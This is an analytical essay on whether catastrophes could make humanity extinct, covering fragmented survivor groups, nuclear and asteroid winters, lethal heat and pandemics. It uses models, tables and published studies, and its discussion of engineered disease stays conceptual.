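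A group of 1,000 is more likely to die out than a group of 100,000, so q should rise as the groups get smaller, and the table does not show that small groups are safer. Rodriguez thinks a group of 100,000 has at most an 80% chance of failing. At that limit, eight such groups give a 17% chance of extinction. Dividing the same people into 800 groups of 1,000 would be safer as long as each group had more than about a 0.2% chance of survival. In this model, dividing people up lowers the risk of extinction unless the groups become so small that they have almost no chance of survival.

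The model also helps make sense of the guess of even odds. If q is 99%, the chance of extinction reaches 50% at 69 groups. That is 69,000 survivors in groups of 1,000, which is inside Rodriguez's range, or 6,900 in groups of 100, which is slightly below it. Nobody has measured q, so the agreement doesn't confirm the guess, but it shows what someone who accepts the guess might have to believe.

One commenter pointed out that Rodriguez calls a 99% failure rate implausible for large groups, but also expects fighting and hunger to reduce 4 billion people to between 10 million and 100 million, killing about 99% of them. Both claims can be true if a few members of most groups survive. But the model's calculation should start with the much smaller number of people left after the fighting.

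### When the groups share a fate

The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez warns repeatedly that the risk is higher if they are linked. A common cause with probability c changes the formula in the same way as it did for a species' regions:

P(extinction) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

If q is again 99% and c is 5%, the chance of extinction with 800 groups rises from about 0.03% to just over 5%. Ten times as many groups would still leave it at 5%, but halving c would halve it. Adding groups helps a great deal when there are few, since going from 80 to 800 cuts the risk from 48% to 5%, but after that only a smaller c makes much difference.

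Several things could create a common cause:

- *A shared environment.* A nuclear winter would be worse in some places than in others, but it would affect every group's harvest.
- *Contact.* Travellers who bring seeds, skills and marriage partners can also bring a disease.
- *Confinement.* If only part of Australia remained habitable, one drought or one use of a nuclear weapon could reach everybody.
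- *Shared supplies.* Tinned food, fuel and medicine age at much the same rate everywhere, so groups that never learned to replace them could all fail in the same decade.
- *Shared psychology.* Rodriguez suggests that survivors everywhere might be too shocked or distrustful to cooperate.

Radioactive fallout is a weaker candidate for causing human extinction. Rodriguez estimates that a war with today's American and Russian arsenals would make as much as 7.5% of the land in the Northern Hemisphere lethally radioactive. That could kill an enormous number of people, but would leave many places to live.

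Uncertainty about q, each group's chance of failing, has the same effect as a common cause. Even if the groups fail independently for any given q, they all face the same unknown conditions. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that each of 800 groups has a 99% chance of failing, but thinks there is a 10% chance that conditions are far worse and the true figure is 99.99%. Under the worse conditions, the chance that all 800 groups die out is 92%. The overall chance of extinction is therefore about 9%, compared with about 1 in 3,000 if the 99% figure were certain.

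Isolation keeps out infection but exposes a small group to inbreeding, a shortage of partners and the loss of skills. The best arrangement is probably many groups that meet occasionally, because a few marriages between groups in each generation would do a lot to limit inbreeding, while an epidemic usually needs more frequent contact to keep going. But survivors would struggle to know when it was safe to meet.

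### Conflict, avoidance and a second disaster

Rodriguez names persistent avoidance as one of the main uncertainties about a scenario in which 99.99% of people die. If small bands feared disease or violence enough to stay away from everyone else, every band might remain below the genetic minimum. Rodriguez considers this extremely unlikely to last a full generation across thousands of groups, because larger communities can divide up work and live better. Rodriguez also told Wiblin and Harris that a single group of around 300 could be enough to rebuild the species, so humanity could recover even if most bands stayed apart.

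Conflict is harder to dismiss. Rodriguez expects fighting to die down once there is enough food for the survivors, because further violence would then be irrational. Commenters replied that people also fight for power or revenge, and that groups that would prefer peace may attack because they expect to be attacked. Sociologists have found that people usually cooperate after hurricanes and earthquakes, but they can expect outside help then.

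Ordinary fighting would be very unlikely to kill everybody in hundreds of scattered groups. The greater danger is that some group regains control of nuclear or biological weapons. Rodriguez doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could use them. A commenter replies that this protection would be temporary, because survivors may regain the weapons as they recover, before they rebuild governments and treaties. This danger might even be greater after a partial collapse than after a complete one, because the weapons and the means to deliver them would still work.

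The catastrophe could leave other dangers behind, such as the engineered disease that caused it. People might also come to depend on scavenging, which uses up supplies and teaches few of the skills they will need later. Rodriguez cites David Denkenberger, an expert on feeding people after disasters, in support. Denkenberger commented that he doesn't expect extinction even if something blocks the sun, but he thinks the probability is not negligible.

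Rodriguez deliberately leaves out a second, unrelated catastrophe, and that omission matters more the longer recovery takes. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that a population growing as fast as early farmers did would take about 240 years to increase tenfold. At that rate, 80,000 people would need 480 years to reach 8 million. If each of those years had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that a population that small could not survive, the chance of one happening before they reached 8 million would be about 5%, however many groups they lived in.

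## Loss of food or of habitable land

Rodriguez started from death tolls chosen in advance and asked what the survivors would do next, but some disasters might leave them no chance to act. Farms on every continent depend on the same sun and atmosphere, so an event that blocks sunlight or overheats the planet would harm them all at once. Because such an event would not target people, it could kill everyone only by making every inhabited place unliveable or by lasting longer than anyone's food.

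### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear winter would begin with fires. A nuclear explosion over a city can start them kilometres away, and they may merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and drives hot smoke upwards. The effect on the climate depends on how high the smoke goes. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, smoke in the troposphere (the lowest layer of the atmosphere) lasts only about a week, mostly because rain washes it out. Smoke that reaches the dry stratosphere above can last for years. Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so it keeps rising. Winds then spread it round the world, making the land below darker, colder and drier, even in countries that took no part in the war.

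In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how soot from a nuclear war could lead to famine. They ran a climate model with each of six amounts of soot, then fed the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries. The five smaller amounts come from hypothetical wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest from one between Russia and the United States and its allies.

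| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed by the bombs | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

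With 5 million tonnes of soot, the main crops yield about 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, average temperatures over cropland fall by up to 14.8°C, while the world as a whole was only about 5°C cooler than today during the last ice age. Crop calories then fall by around 90% in the third and fourth years, and the climate takes about a decade to recover.

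To estimate deaths from crop losses, Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, that people eat everything in storage in the first year, and that half the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people instead. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as it can 1,911 kilocalories a day and the rest nothing. The countries in the study had 6.7 billion people in 2010. Even after the largest war, about 1.4 billion of them would have enough to eat, though this figure doesn't subtract people killed by the bombs.

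The losses would vary widely between countries. The United States, Russia and China would each lose about 99% of their food calories in the second year. India would lose about two-thirds, and the remainder could in principle feed several hundred million people. Australia would do far better than most countries, because wheat would provide almost half of its calories once trade stopped, and spring wheat in the model grows there about as well as before or better. That result depends partly on the researchers' assumption that winter wheat, for which they had no model, would do as well as spring wheat.

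The study leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, sudden killing frosts and the loss of pollinating insects, all of which would make the famine worse. It also leaves out most of what farmers might do to adapt. It does not account for the increase in ultraviolet light that would occur because hot smoke in the stratosphere destroys ozone. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the harm to people from this increase would be smaller than the early deaths from explosions and hunger, but notes that few studies have examined the effects on ecosystems during a nuclear winter.

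### Whether the soot would rise high enough

Xia and colleagues took the amounts of soot from earlier work. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to calculate the amount by simulating a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. They modelled the fireballs, the spread of the fires and the rise of the smoke. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million that earlier studies had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain could remove it, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

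The Los Alamos team also ran their model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly at altitudes of about 9 to 13 km, and it produced about as much global cooling as earlier models had. Researchers therefore disagree mainly about how much soot would rise that high, and much less about what it would do there.

Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, found that the climate effects of such an exchange depend on how much fuel the fires burn. In simulations where the fires burned 10 kg of fuel per square metre, the soot soon left the air and the average global climate didn't change. When a hundred simultaneous firestorms burned 160 kg per square metre, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations, a difference that would matter greatly to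 people living on stored food.

How high smoke rises also depends on moisture. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, concluded that a firestorm's smoke reaches the stratosphere only if water vapour in the plume condenses, which adds to the fire's own heat and lifts the smoke higher. A fire in the same city might therefore send soot into the stratosphere on a humid day but not on a dry one.

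The only nuclear firestorm on record is the one at Hiroshima, and until recently nobody had a good measurement of its height. Starr (2026), in *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*, describes how David Romps and colleagues estimated it from the log of the *Enola Gay*, the plane that dropped the bomb. The navigator wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when the plane was at least 750 km away and about 7.4 km up. A military memorandum recorded that haze had ended the crew's view, not the curve of the Earth, so the top of the cloud must still have been above the horizon. If light travelled in straight lines, the greatest distance at which an observer at height h₁ could see a cloud top at height h₂ would be roughly:

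d = √(2Rh₁) + √(2Rh₂)

R is the radius of the Earth, about 6,371 km. For a distance of 750 km, the cloud top would have to be about 15 km up. Air bends light slightly towards the ground, which lets people see further, so the true minimum is lower. Romps and colleagues reconstructed that day's weather and put the minimum at 11.3 km, with 95% confidence.

This is evidence against any model that keeps the smoke of a burning city within a few kilometres of the ground. However, it gives only a minimum height for the top of the cloud, not the amount of soot at that height. That minimum is also slightly below the 12 km that Reisner and colleagues treat as the top of the weather. Sunlight might have lifted the soot further, as it lifted some smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 from 14 km to 30 km. The National Academies estimate that about a quarter of this wildfire smoke reached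 the stratosphere, but the margin of error is almost as large as the estimate. Wildfire smoke is also a poor guide to city smoke. The Australian smoke was only about 2.5% black carbon, whereas some simulations of nuclear war assume pure black carbon, which would rise much faster and stay up longer.

One critic calculates that in the Los Alamos model, only about 6% of the soot reaches the stratosphere even with a very heavy load of fuel, and argues that the model can't reproduce the firestorms of the Second World War. Its published results also cover only a regional war, and nobody can safely scale them up to thousands of larger weapons. But because so little soot reaches the stratosphere in the regional simulations, the model would presumably also produce less stratospheric soot in a larger war than Xia and colleagues assume.

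The National Academies found that the uncertainty is greatest at the two ends of the chain, in the fires and their smoke and in human behaviour. They did no modelling of their own and did not choose between the two sides. They also criticised earlier studies for assuming that countries would use their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. The largest war they propose for future studies involves 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the largest scenario of Xia and colleagues.

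Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly don't. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, suspects that the laboratories' interest in a credible first strike has influenced their judgement, since a threat to strike first isn't credible if the resulting cooling would starve the attacker. Ross may be right about the motive, but that doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

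### How likely a nuclear winter is to kill everyone

The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, a co-author of Xia's and a leading proponent of nuclear winter theory, lectured on it in October 2026. CISAC's announcement of the lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), gives a range of published death tolls from zero to the population of the Earth. It suggests that hunger and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many people as the explosions. Very few scientists have tried to estimate the probability that nobody would survive.

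One of them, Luke Oman, had helped to model the 150-million-tonne scenario in 2007. A few years later, the researcher Carl Shulman asked him how likely it was to leave nobody alive. Oman put the probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He reasoned from the Toba eruption, which he considered a comparable shock that people had survived. Most of the soot would start in the Northern Hemisphere, and he gave the climate there a 20–30% chance of becoming materially worse than after Toba, compared with only 1–5% in the Southern Hemisphere. Extinction requires people to die out in both, so the risk depends largely on the milder hemisphere. He expected the survivors to live mainly by fishing and by farming with little fuel or fertiliser, and thought 1,000 to 5,000 people would be enough to continue the species.

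These figures imply great confidence in human resilience. Suppose extinction could happen only if the Southern Hemisphere fared worse than it did after Toba, and the chance of it faring that badly is 1%. For the overall risk to be 1 in 10,000, the chance of extinction in that case must be only 1%. If that chance were 10%, the overall risk would be 1 in 1,000.

Oman had never made an estimate like this before, and he wondered whether the gap between killing 99% of people and killing 100% was really as large as he supposed. Two colleagues he consulted also thought the risk very low, but gave no figures. He was most uncertain about the Toba eruption. If it had cooled the climate much less than he assumed and had still nearly wiped people out, he said, the risk from nuclear winter would be significantly higher.

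Later evidence supports the first half of that worry, since Toba seems to have been mild in East Africa, but not the second, since there is no sign that it nearly ended the species. Surviving a mild shock is weak evidence that humanity would survive a severe one, so this removes most of the support for Oman's estimate, though it doesn't show that the estimate is too low. The case for survival then depends on where food would still be available.

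Jeffrey Ladish reached a similar conclusion in 2020, putting the risk of extinction from a full-scale nuclear war at under 1%. Even if each of the roughly 14,000 warheads then in existence had a yield of one megaton, well above the likely average, together they could flatten about 2.2 million square kilometres. Ladish compares this with 10.2 million square kilometres of cities, but that is 2% of the Earth's whole surface, including oceans. Two per cent of the land is about 3 million, which is still more than the warheads could flatten, and no country plans to attack every city. Fallout would spread more widely but unevenly, and the worst of it would decay within weeks. The remaining threat is nuclear winter, in which Ladish expects some farming to continue near the equator. Ladish also finds the Los Alamos results more convincing than models that predict worse outcomes.

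Shulman replied that the risk depends on the size of the arsenals, which could grow. The world had 70,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War, when the world economy was much smaller. Shulman calculates that if the United States and China spent as large a share of their income on weapons as countries did in the 1950s, their arsenals could reach millions of warheads in a decade or so. Countries fighting such a war might also use biological weapons. Shulman still puts the risk of extinction this century from nuclear weapons alone well below 0.1%.

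Oman agreed that a hundred times as many weapons would make a difference, but thought the damage would grow more slowly than the number of weapons because there are only so many cities to burn. The spread of the targets might matter more, because a war that burned cities in Brazil, South Africa and Australia would put soot directly into the Southern Hemisphere, where Oman expected people to survive.

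### What would keep some people alive

Preventing human extinction in a nuclear winter would take far less food than feeding everyone. A person eating 1,911 kilocalories a day needs roughly 200 kg of grain a year. Five thousand people, the top of Oman's range, would need about 10,000 tonnes to last ten years. A large grain ship carries several times that much. The grain would have to stay dry, and its owners would have to stop hungry neighbours from taking it, but the world's stores hold enough for thousands of such groups.

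Fishing, too, could keep millions of people alive but do almost nothing to prevent a famine among billions. Wild fish from the sea provide only about 0.5% of the calories people eat, which in a population of 6.7 billion is enough to feed over 30 million. The sea is also less affected than the land, because water loses heat slowly. With 150 million tonnes of soot, the growth of the plankton that feed the fish falls by 37%, compared with the 90% fall in crops. If the catch halved, it could still feed more than 15 million people, provided they had boats and didn't eat only fish.

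Farmers could move their crops too. Xia and colleagues assumed that every field stayed where it is now and that farmers didn't switch to hardier varieties. But growers in the tropics might plant potatoes or barley where it had become too cold for rice. They would need seed, and they would have to switch before their stores ran out after the first failed harvest. After Tambora, an Indonesian volcano, erupted in 1815, New England had a "year without a summer". Farmers there sold livestock they couldn't feed and ate fish they had thought unfit to eat.

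Some foods need little sunlight or none. Mushrooms grow on dead wood, which would be plentiful in a nuclear winter. Some insects live on plant waste, and certain seaweeds grow in dim light. Factories can turn plant fibre into sugar, and bacteria can make protein from methane or hydrogen. Both of these processes need electricity, chemicals and spare parts, so they would help most in a country whose industry still worked. A band of survivors after a collapse of civilisation could grow mushrooms but probably couldn't run a bacterial protein factory.

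*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines a case much worse than any of the war scenarios, in which nobody can grow crops outdoors, gather wild plants or catch fish, and the United States has to feed itself without trade. The country would have to build up other ways of making food before its existing supplies ran out. This is a deliberate worst case, which the paper describes as unlikely to result from nuclear winter, climate change or biological warfare. It still bears on extinction, because a country that could feed even a small part of its population under those conditions would get some people through nearly any shorter or milder disaster.

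Remote islands combine several of these advantages. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island nations as refuges from a disaster that reduces sunlight, and found Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu among the most promising. The surrounding ocean moderates the cold, and all of them except Iceland are in the Southern Hemisphere. New Zealand normally produces far more food than its people eat.

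It also imports most of its fuel and machinery, so its farms might lack diesel and spare parts just as they became essential. Xia and colleagues expect refugees to head for Australia and New Zealand, and Australia might be a target because of its alliance with the United States. These problems could cause terrible losses and even the collapse of both countries. But the winter would kill every New Zealander only if it ruined the fishing and the pasture as well as the economy, and none of the models of existing arsenals shows damage close to that.

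### A ten-kilometre asteroid and very large eruptions

An impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs would set off the same chain of events on a much larger scale. In 2017 Charles Bardeen, Toon and colleagues simulated the climate after a ten-kilometre asteroid had started fires around the world and put 15,000 million tonnes of soot into the air, a hundred times as much as the largest nuclear war would. In the simulation, too little sunlight reached the ground for over a year for plants to grow. The continents cooled by as much as 28°C, and the middle latitudes stayed below freezing for three to four years. The oceans, the coasts and parts of the tropics stayed above freezing.

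If it were too dark for plants to grow, nobody could farm, and most fish would starve along with the plankton. Moving crops would not help until the light returned, and islands would lose much of their advantage. For the first year or two, people would have to live on stored food or on dead matter, such as wood used to grow mushrooms. Nearly everyone would die, since the world's food stores would feed everybody for only a few months.

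But the darkness would end, and the world's grain stores could feed many small groups for several years. The survivors would also need fuel, shelter from the cold and, once the soot cleared, protection from ultraviolet light, because the hot smoke would have destroyed much of the ozone layer. Jean-Marc Salotti argued in 2022 that some people would survive the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid. This seems likely if at least a few well-supplied groups were far from the impact and learned quickly that they had to ration. Astronomers might also see the asteroid years ahead, leaving time to deflect it or store food, whereas a nuclear war would probably come with almost no warning.

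According to Toon's lecture announcement, about 75% of known species died out after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, an event physically similar to a nuclear winter but more extreme. None of the animals that died could stockpile food on the scale that humans can. The case for humans surviving another such impact therefore depends mainly on food storage and planning, and much less on their wide range or varied diet.

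Very large eruptions also dim the sun, but with sulphur gases rather than the soot that cities produce. The gases turn into a bright haze that reflects sunlight back into space and usually clears within one to several years. Enikos' *Όταν ξύπνησαν οι «γίγαντες»* (2026), a Greek news article, reports research suggesting that some ancient super-eruptions led to cooling that lasted hundreds of years. If so, the harm would outlast any store of food. However, such long cooling isn't necessarily severe, and hunter-gatherers lived through entire ice ages. The danger would still lie in the first few harvests after an eruption, and even then farmers in the least affected regions would probably bring in some crops.

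Flood basalt eruptions are more serious. They can continue for hundreds of thousands of years, and their gases can heat the planet long after each haze has cleared. Eruptions of this kind caused the end-Permian extinction.

### Lasting heat

People can protect themselves from cold with clothes and fire, but no clothing can protect them from humid heat above a certain limit. That limit is expressed as a wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. Human skin stays at about 35°C, so when the wet-bulb temperature reaches that level, sweat can no longer carry away the heat the body produces. Even a healthy person resting naked in the shade, in front of a fan, would overheat and die within hours.

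Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that about 7°C of global warming would start to push some regions past this limit, and that 11–12°C would do the same to the places where most people now live. Laboratory tests by Vecellio and colleagues in 2022 suggest that the real limit is lower, nearer to 31°C in humid conditions, even for healthy young adults. Old people and outdoor workers are in danger well below that.

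The roughly 3°C of warming expected by 2100 under current policies would make some places deadly during heatwaves, but vast areas would remain far below the limit of heat that people can survive. Even if 12°C of warming made the places where most people now live uninhabitable, people could still live in Canada, Siberia, Patagonia and many highlands, since air cools by about 6°C for every kilometre of height. About 50 million years ago, the Earth was over 10°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and mammals were thriving on several continents. Under harsher conditions at the end of the Permian, land animals escaped the heat by shifting towards the poles.

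A move on that scale would not be peaceful or easy. Soils in the far north are often poor, and billions of people would want to cross borders. But humanity would avoid extinction if even a few thousand people could live and raise children somewhere, and they clearly could under any warming now expected.

Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including worldwide collapse and eventual extinction. They were less concerned about people dying of heat than about warming setting off other disasters. For example, failed harvests in several regions at once might lead to wars, and a hotter climate might make it harder to recover from a pandemic. They also noted that the climate could prove more sensitive to greenhouse gases than expected, and that climate change had played a part in every mass extinction.

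Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that scientists had, if anything, relied too much on extreme climate scenarios rather than neglected them. In a long review of the risk published the same year, John Halstead struggled to build a model that put the probability of climate change directly causing extinction above 1 in 100,000.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Halstead's figure is for extinction caused directly by warming, while Kemp and colleagues worry mostly about indirect effects and about catastrophes that leave survivors. Someone could accept both a direct risk of 1 in 100,000 and a serious chance that warming contributes to the death of a tenth of humanity. They disagree mainly about how much warming adds to other risks, such as nuclear war. If warming raised the chance of a full-scale war this century from 10% to 15%, and such a war had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing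 extinction, warming would add 1 in 200,000 to the risk of extinction. The indirect risk is large only if warming might trigger a disaster that could itself kill everyone.

### A shock that ends and a change that doesn't

A nuclear winter or an asteroid winter is sudden and severe but temporary, so survivors can live on stored supplies without replacing them, as long as the supplies last until harvests return. If the planet changed permanently, no store would be big enough, and people would have to produce food and raise children under the new conditions indefinitely. The table is for a hypothetical case in which all the survivors live in one refuge that has the same chance of failing every year.

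| Yearly chance that the refuge fails | Chance it lasts 10 years | Chance it lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 90% |

A shelter with a 1% yearly risk of failing would probably last through a nuclear winter but would almost certainly fail within a thousand years. Ordinary global warming lasts much longer than a nuclear winter, but it is the lesser threat to the species because it is slow and leaves whole regions where people can farm and live in large numbers. A permanent change would be much more dangerous if it came too fast for people to adapt and left only small refuges or none.

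No natural process seems likely to do this to humanity soon. It might happen if somebody with great industrial power deliberately heated the planet as much as possible and continued after people had begun to flee. The cool regions that protect people from ordinary warming would then shrink every year, and moving towards the poles would help only for a while. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND considered this a more serious extinction threat than nuclear war. But it would take years, everybody could measure the warming, and governments would have strong reasons to stop it while they still could.

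## Whether disease could kill everyone

A contagious disease usually needs people to carry it to new places, whereas a nuclear winter would affect even uninhabited ones. Humanity's large numbers and wide range are therefore both a protection and a risk. More people and more travel give a disease more chances to spread, which is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class pandemics as vector risks. But each person who dies or becomes immune leaves one fewer to infect, and this normally ends an epidemic before it reaches everyone.

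### Why epidemics run out of people

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If R is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. This growth can't last, because more and more of the people a sick person meets have already had the disease. Once only a third of the population can still catch it, each case infects one other person on average, and the epidemic then starts to shrink. It still infects many more people as it shrinks, because so many are ill at the peak.

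A textbook equation gives the final size of the epidemic:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

Suppose each infected person exposes R others at random, and let z be the share of people ever infected. By the end of the epidemic, the average person will have been exposed Rz times. The chance of escaping every exposure is e^(−Rz), which must equal the share never infected, 1 − z. With R = 3, z is about 94%. The other 6%, some 480 million of 8 billion people, never catch the disease, even without a vaccine or any attempt to avoid it.

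| R | Share ever infected | Never infected, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 3.3 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 480 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 56 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 360,000 |
| 15 | 99.99997% | 2,400 |

This protection is very weak against the most contagious diseases. Epidemiologists usually put R for measles at 12 to 18, and in the equation the expected number of people missed falls below one when R is about 23. But measles kills only a small share of the people who catch it. To threaten the species, a disease would also have to be extremely deadly. If a disease with R = 3 killed 99% of the people it infected, about 75 million would survive the infection and another 480 million would never catch it.

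The equation assumes that everyone mixes at random, that everyone is equally easy to infect, that nobody changes their behaviour, and that one infection either kills or gives lasting immunity. Most of these assumptions make the epidemic look bigger than a real one would be. A herder in Mongolia, for example, mostly meets people who live nearby. People with many contacts tend to catch a disease early, and it then spreads more slowly among the rest. People also stay at home when their neighbours start dying.

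Other assumptions are too optimistic. The equation leaves out sources of infection other than people, such as animals or water. It also assumes, for a deadly disease, that the sick meet fewer people as the population shrinks. If survivors instead keep gathering, so that each sick person meets as many people as before, and the disease kills everyone it infects, there are no immune people to slow its spread. The sick then become a growing share of the living whenever R is above 1, and in the simplest model of this kind nobody survives.

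### When disease does wipe out a species

De Castro and Bolker (2005), in *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction*, reviewed how disease can drive wild species extinct. In the simplest models, a parasite with a single host species always dies out before its host if it spreads less as the host becomes scarce. Field studies most often report exceptions where the host population was already small, or where the disease had a reservoir, meaning another host or a place where it persists. Extinction is also possible if transmission doesn't fall as the host becomes scarce.

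Black rats reached Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, by ship in 1899, and both native rat species disappeared within about ten years. In 2008 Kelly Wyatt and colleagues tested a small number of museum specimens and found a blood parasite in native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in earlier ones. The native rats were vulnerable because they lived on only one island and the black rats could keep infecting them however few were left. In Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician at Johns Hopkins University, names one of the two species, Maclear's rat, as the only example of a mammal that a disease may have eliminated entirely.

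Chytrid fungus, which attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians, has done far more damage. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked it to declines in at least 501 species, including 90 that they presumed extinct, although other researchers questioned the evidence for many of these cases. The fungus can persist even when adult frogs are scarce, because it also infects tolerant species that share a stream with vulnerable ones, and tadpoles, which often survive infection until they become adults. The worst declines were among species with small ranges, which is evidence that a wide range helps protect a species.

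Among Tasmanian devils, transmission of a contagious facial cancer doesn't fall much with density. The devils spread it by biting one another, often while mating, and they seek out mates even when devils are scarce. The disease killed most of the devils in the places it reached, and early models predicted extinction. But the devils have survived, and some populations seem to have become more resistant.

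Extinctions like those on Christmas Island are rare. Katherine Smith and colleagues reported in 2009 that disease had contributed to 3.7% of the extinctions recorded since 1500, not necessarily as the main cause. *Increased threat of disease as species move towards extinction* (Heard, Smith and colleagues, 2013) likewise reports that disease often causes local declines but seldom worldwide ones. Both studies probably miss some cases, since biologists could seldom examine the last members of a species. They still suggest that disease is more likely to wipe out a species already in trouble than a thriving one.

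Humans are too numerous and widespread to face the risks of a small population on one island, but they are less safe from the other two problems. Influenza and plague both persist in animals, and people depend on one another enough that they would keep meeting during an epidemic, if only to get food. A disease that reduced humanity to a few thousand people would also leave the survivors as vulnerable to the next disease as any rare animal.

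### What past epidemics did to people

Neither the influenza pandemic of 1918 nor the Black Death came close to threatening the human species. The influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population, which would be 80–400 million people today, and the Black Death killed 30–50% of Europe's population.

The heaviest known losses were in the Americas after 1492. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the Indigenous population fell by about 90% over the following century or so, as smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases from Europe reached people with no previous exposure to them. War, forced labour and hunger added to the deaths. Six or seven epidemics that each killed 30% would be enough to cause a fall of about that size. Several million people survived across the two continents, though some individual peoples disappeared. This is the best evidence that a large, scattered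 human population can survive repeated severe epidemics, and also that surviving the first doesn't guarantee surviving the next.

Isolation completely protected some communities from the 1918 influenza. The governor of American Samoa heard about the disease by radio and kept ships' passengers from landing, and nobody there died of it. In neighbouring Western Samoa, the authorities let an infected ship dock, and the disease killed about a fifth of the population. The islands had much the same climate and people, so the quarantine almost certainly explains the difference.

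But isolation can make an outbreak worse if it fails. The same influenza killed 72 of about 80 adults in Brevig Mission, a remote village in Alaska. People there had probably had little exposure to earlier strains, and when nearly everyone fell ill at once, few were well enough to fetch food or keep fires burning. Today, even Antarctica is not fully isolated, and COVID-19 reached a Chilean research base there in December 2020. For remote groups to act as the separate lifeboats in Rodriguez's model, they need to hear about a disease before it arrives and be able to do without deliveries until it has passed.

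### Whether somebody always resists

Adalja argues that a pandemic alone probably wouldn't end humanity because the immune system is a broad and effective defence. However many people a disease killed, some resilient group would survive. Adalja adds that people have drugs, vaccines and social distancing and, unlike the rats, aren't trapped on one island.

Australia's rabbits support the argument about resistance. In 1950 the government released myxoma virus to control them, and at first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but it never wiped them out. Within a few years milder strains had largely replaced the original, because rabbits infected with them lived longer and had more time to pass the virus on. The rabbits also became more resistant.

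Still, this is a strong tendency, not a law. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, with only a few dozen known recoveries, though it hardly ever passes from one person to another. Manheim also argues that a disease could have wiped out an isolated group in the distant past without leaving a trace. If so, the absence of any known disease that killed all the humans it reached is weaker evidence than it seems.

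Humanity's survival would also depend on how many people were resistant and where they lived. If one person in a million were immune to a disease that killed everybody else, there would be 8,000 survivors, the bottom of the range where Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not. A city of 10 million would have ten of them. They would have lost nearly everyone they knew and would have to find one another, whereas 8,000 people on an island that the disease never reached would still have their families, boats and gardens. Humanity would therefore be in a much worse position if resistance alone saved 8,000 people than if isolation did.

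In the same Scientific American article, Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge says that extinction by a single cause is mostly science fiction, and that several disasters together are far more likely to cause it. This seems right for natural diseases. An epidemic that kills most people could leave the survivors to face a failed harvest, a war or a second epidemic, with far fewer people able to respond.

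### What deliberate design could change

Natural selection favours diseases that spread, whether or not they kill. People with a disease that kills quickly often have little time to infect others, so mild strains can have an advantage, as they did among the rabbits. Some natural diseases are deadly anyway. HIV kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, and it spread around the world because people can carry it for years before they fall ill. No known natural disease combines extreme lethality with very easy transmission between people. Someone who deliberately altered a pathogen could aim for a combination that selection doesn't favour.

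Engineering could weaken each of the protections people have against natural epidemics. People avoid one another and close borders only once they know there is a danger, so a disease that spread widely before causing symptoms would evade much of that response. Resistance comes partly from earlier exposure to related diseases, which wouldn't help against a sufficiently new one. Distance protects a remote community less well from somebody determined to reach it than from ordinary travellers. If somebody deliberately spread the disease to such communities, an engineered pandemic could be an agency risk as well as a vector risk.

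There are reasons to doubt that anyone could do all of this at once. A pathogen would keep evolving as it spread, and milder variants might again displace deadlier ones. Laboratories can also develop tests and vaccines much faster than they could a few decades ago. A government that wants its own people to live has no use for a weapon that kills everyone, so the likelier sources are an accident or a small group with apocalyptic beliefs. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that later killed people with nerve gas, tried to use anthrax in the 1990s and failed, but one failed attempt is weak evidence of what better-equipped people could do later.

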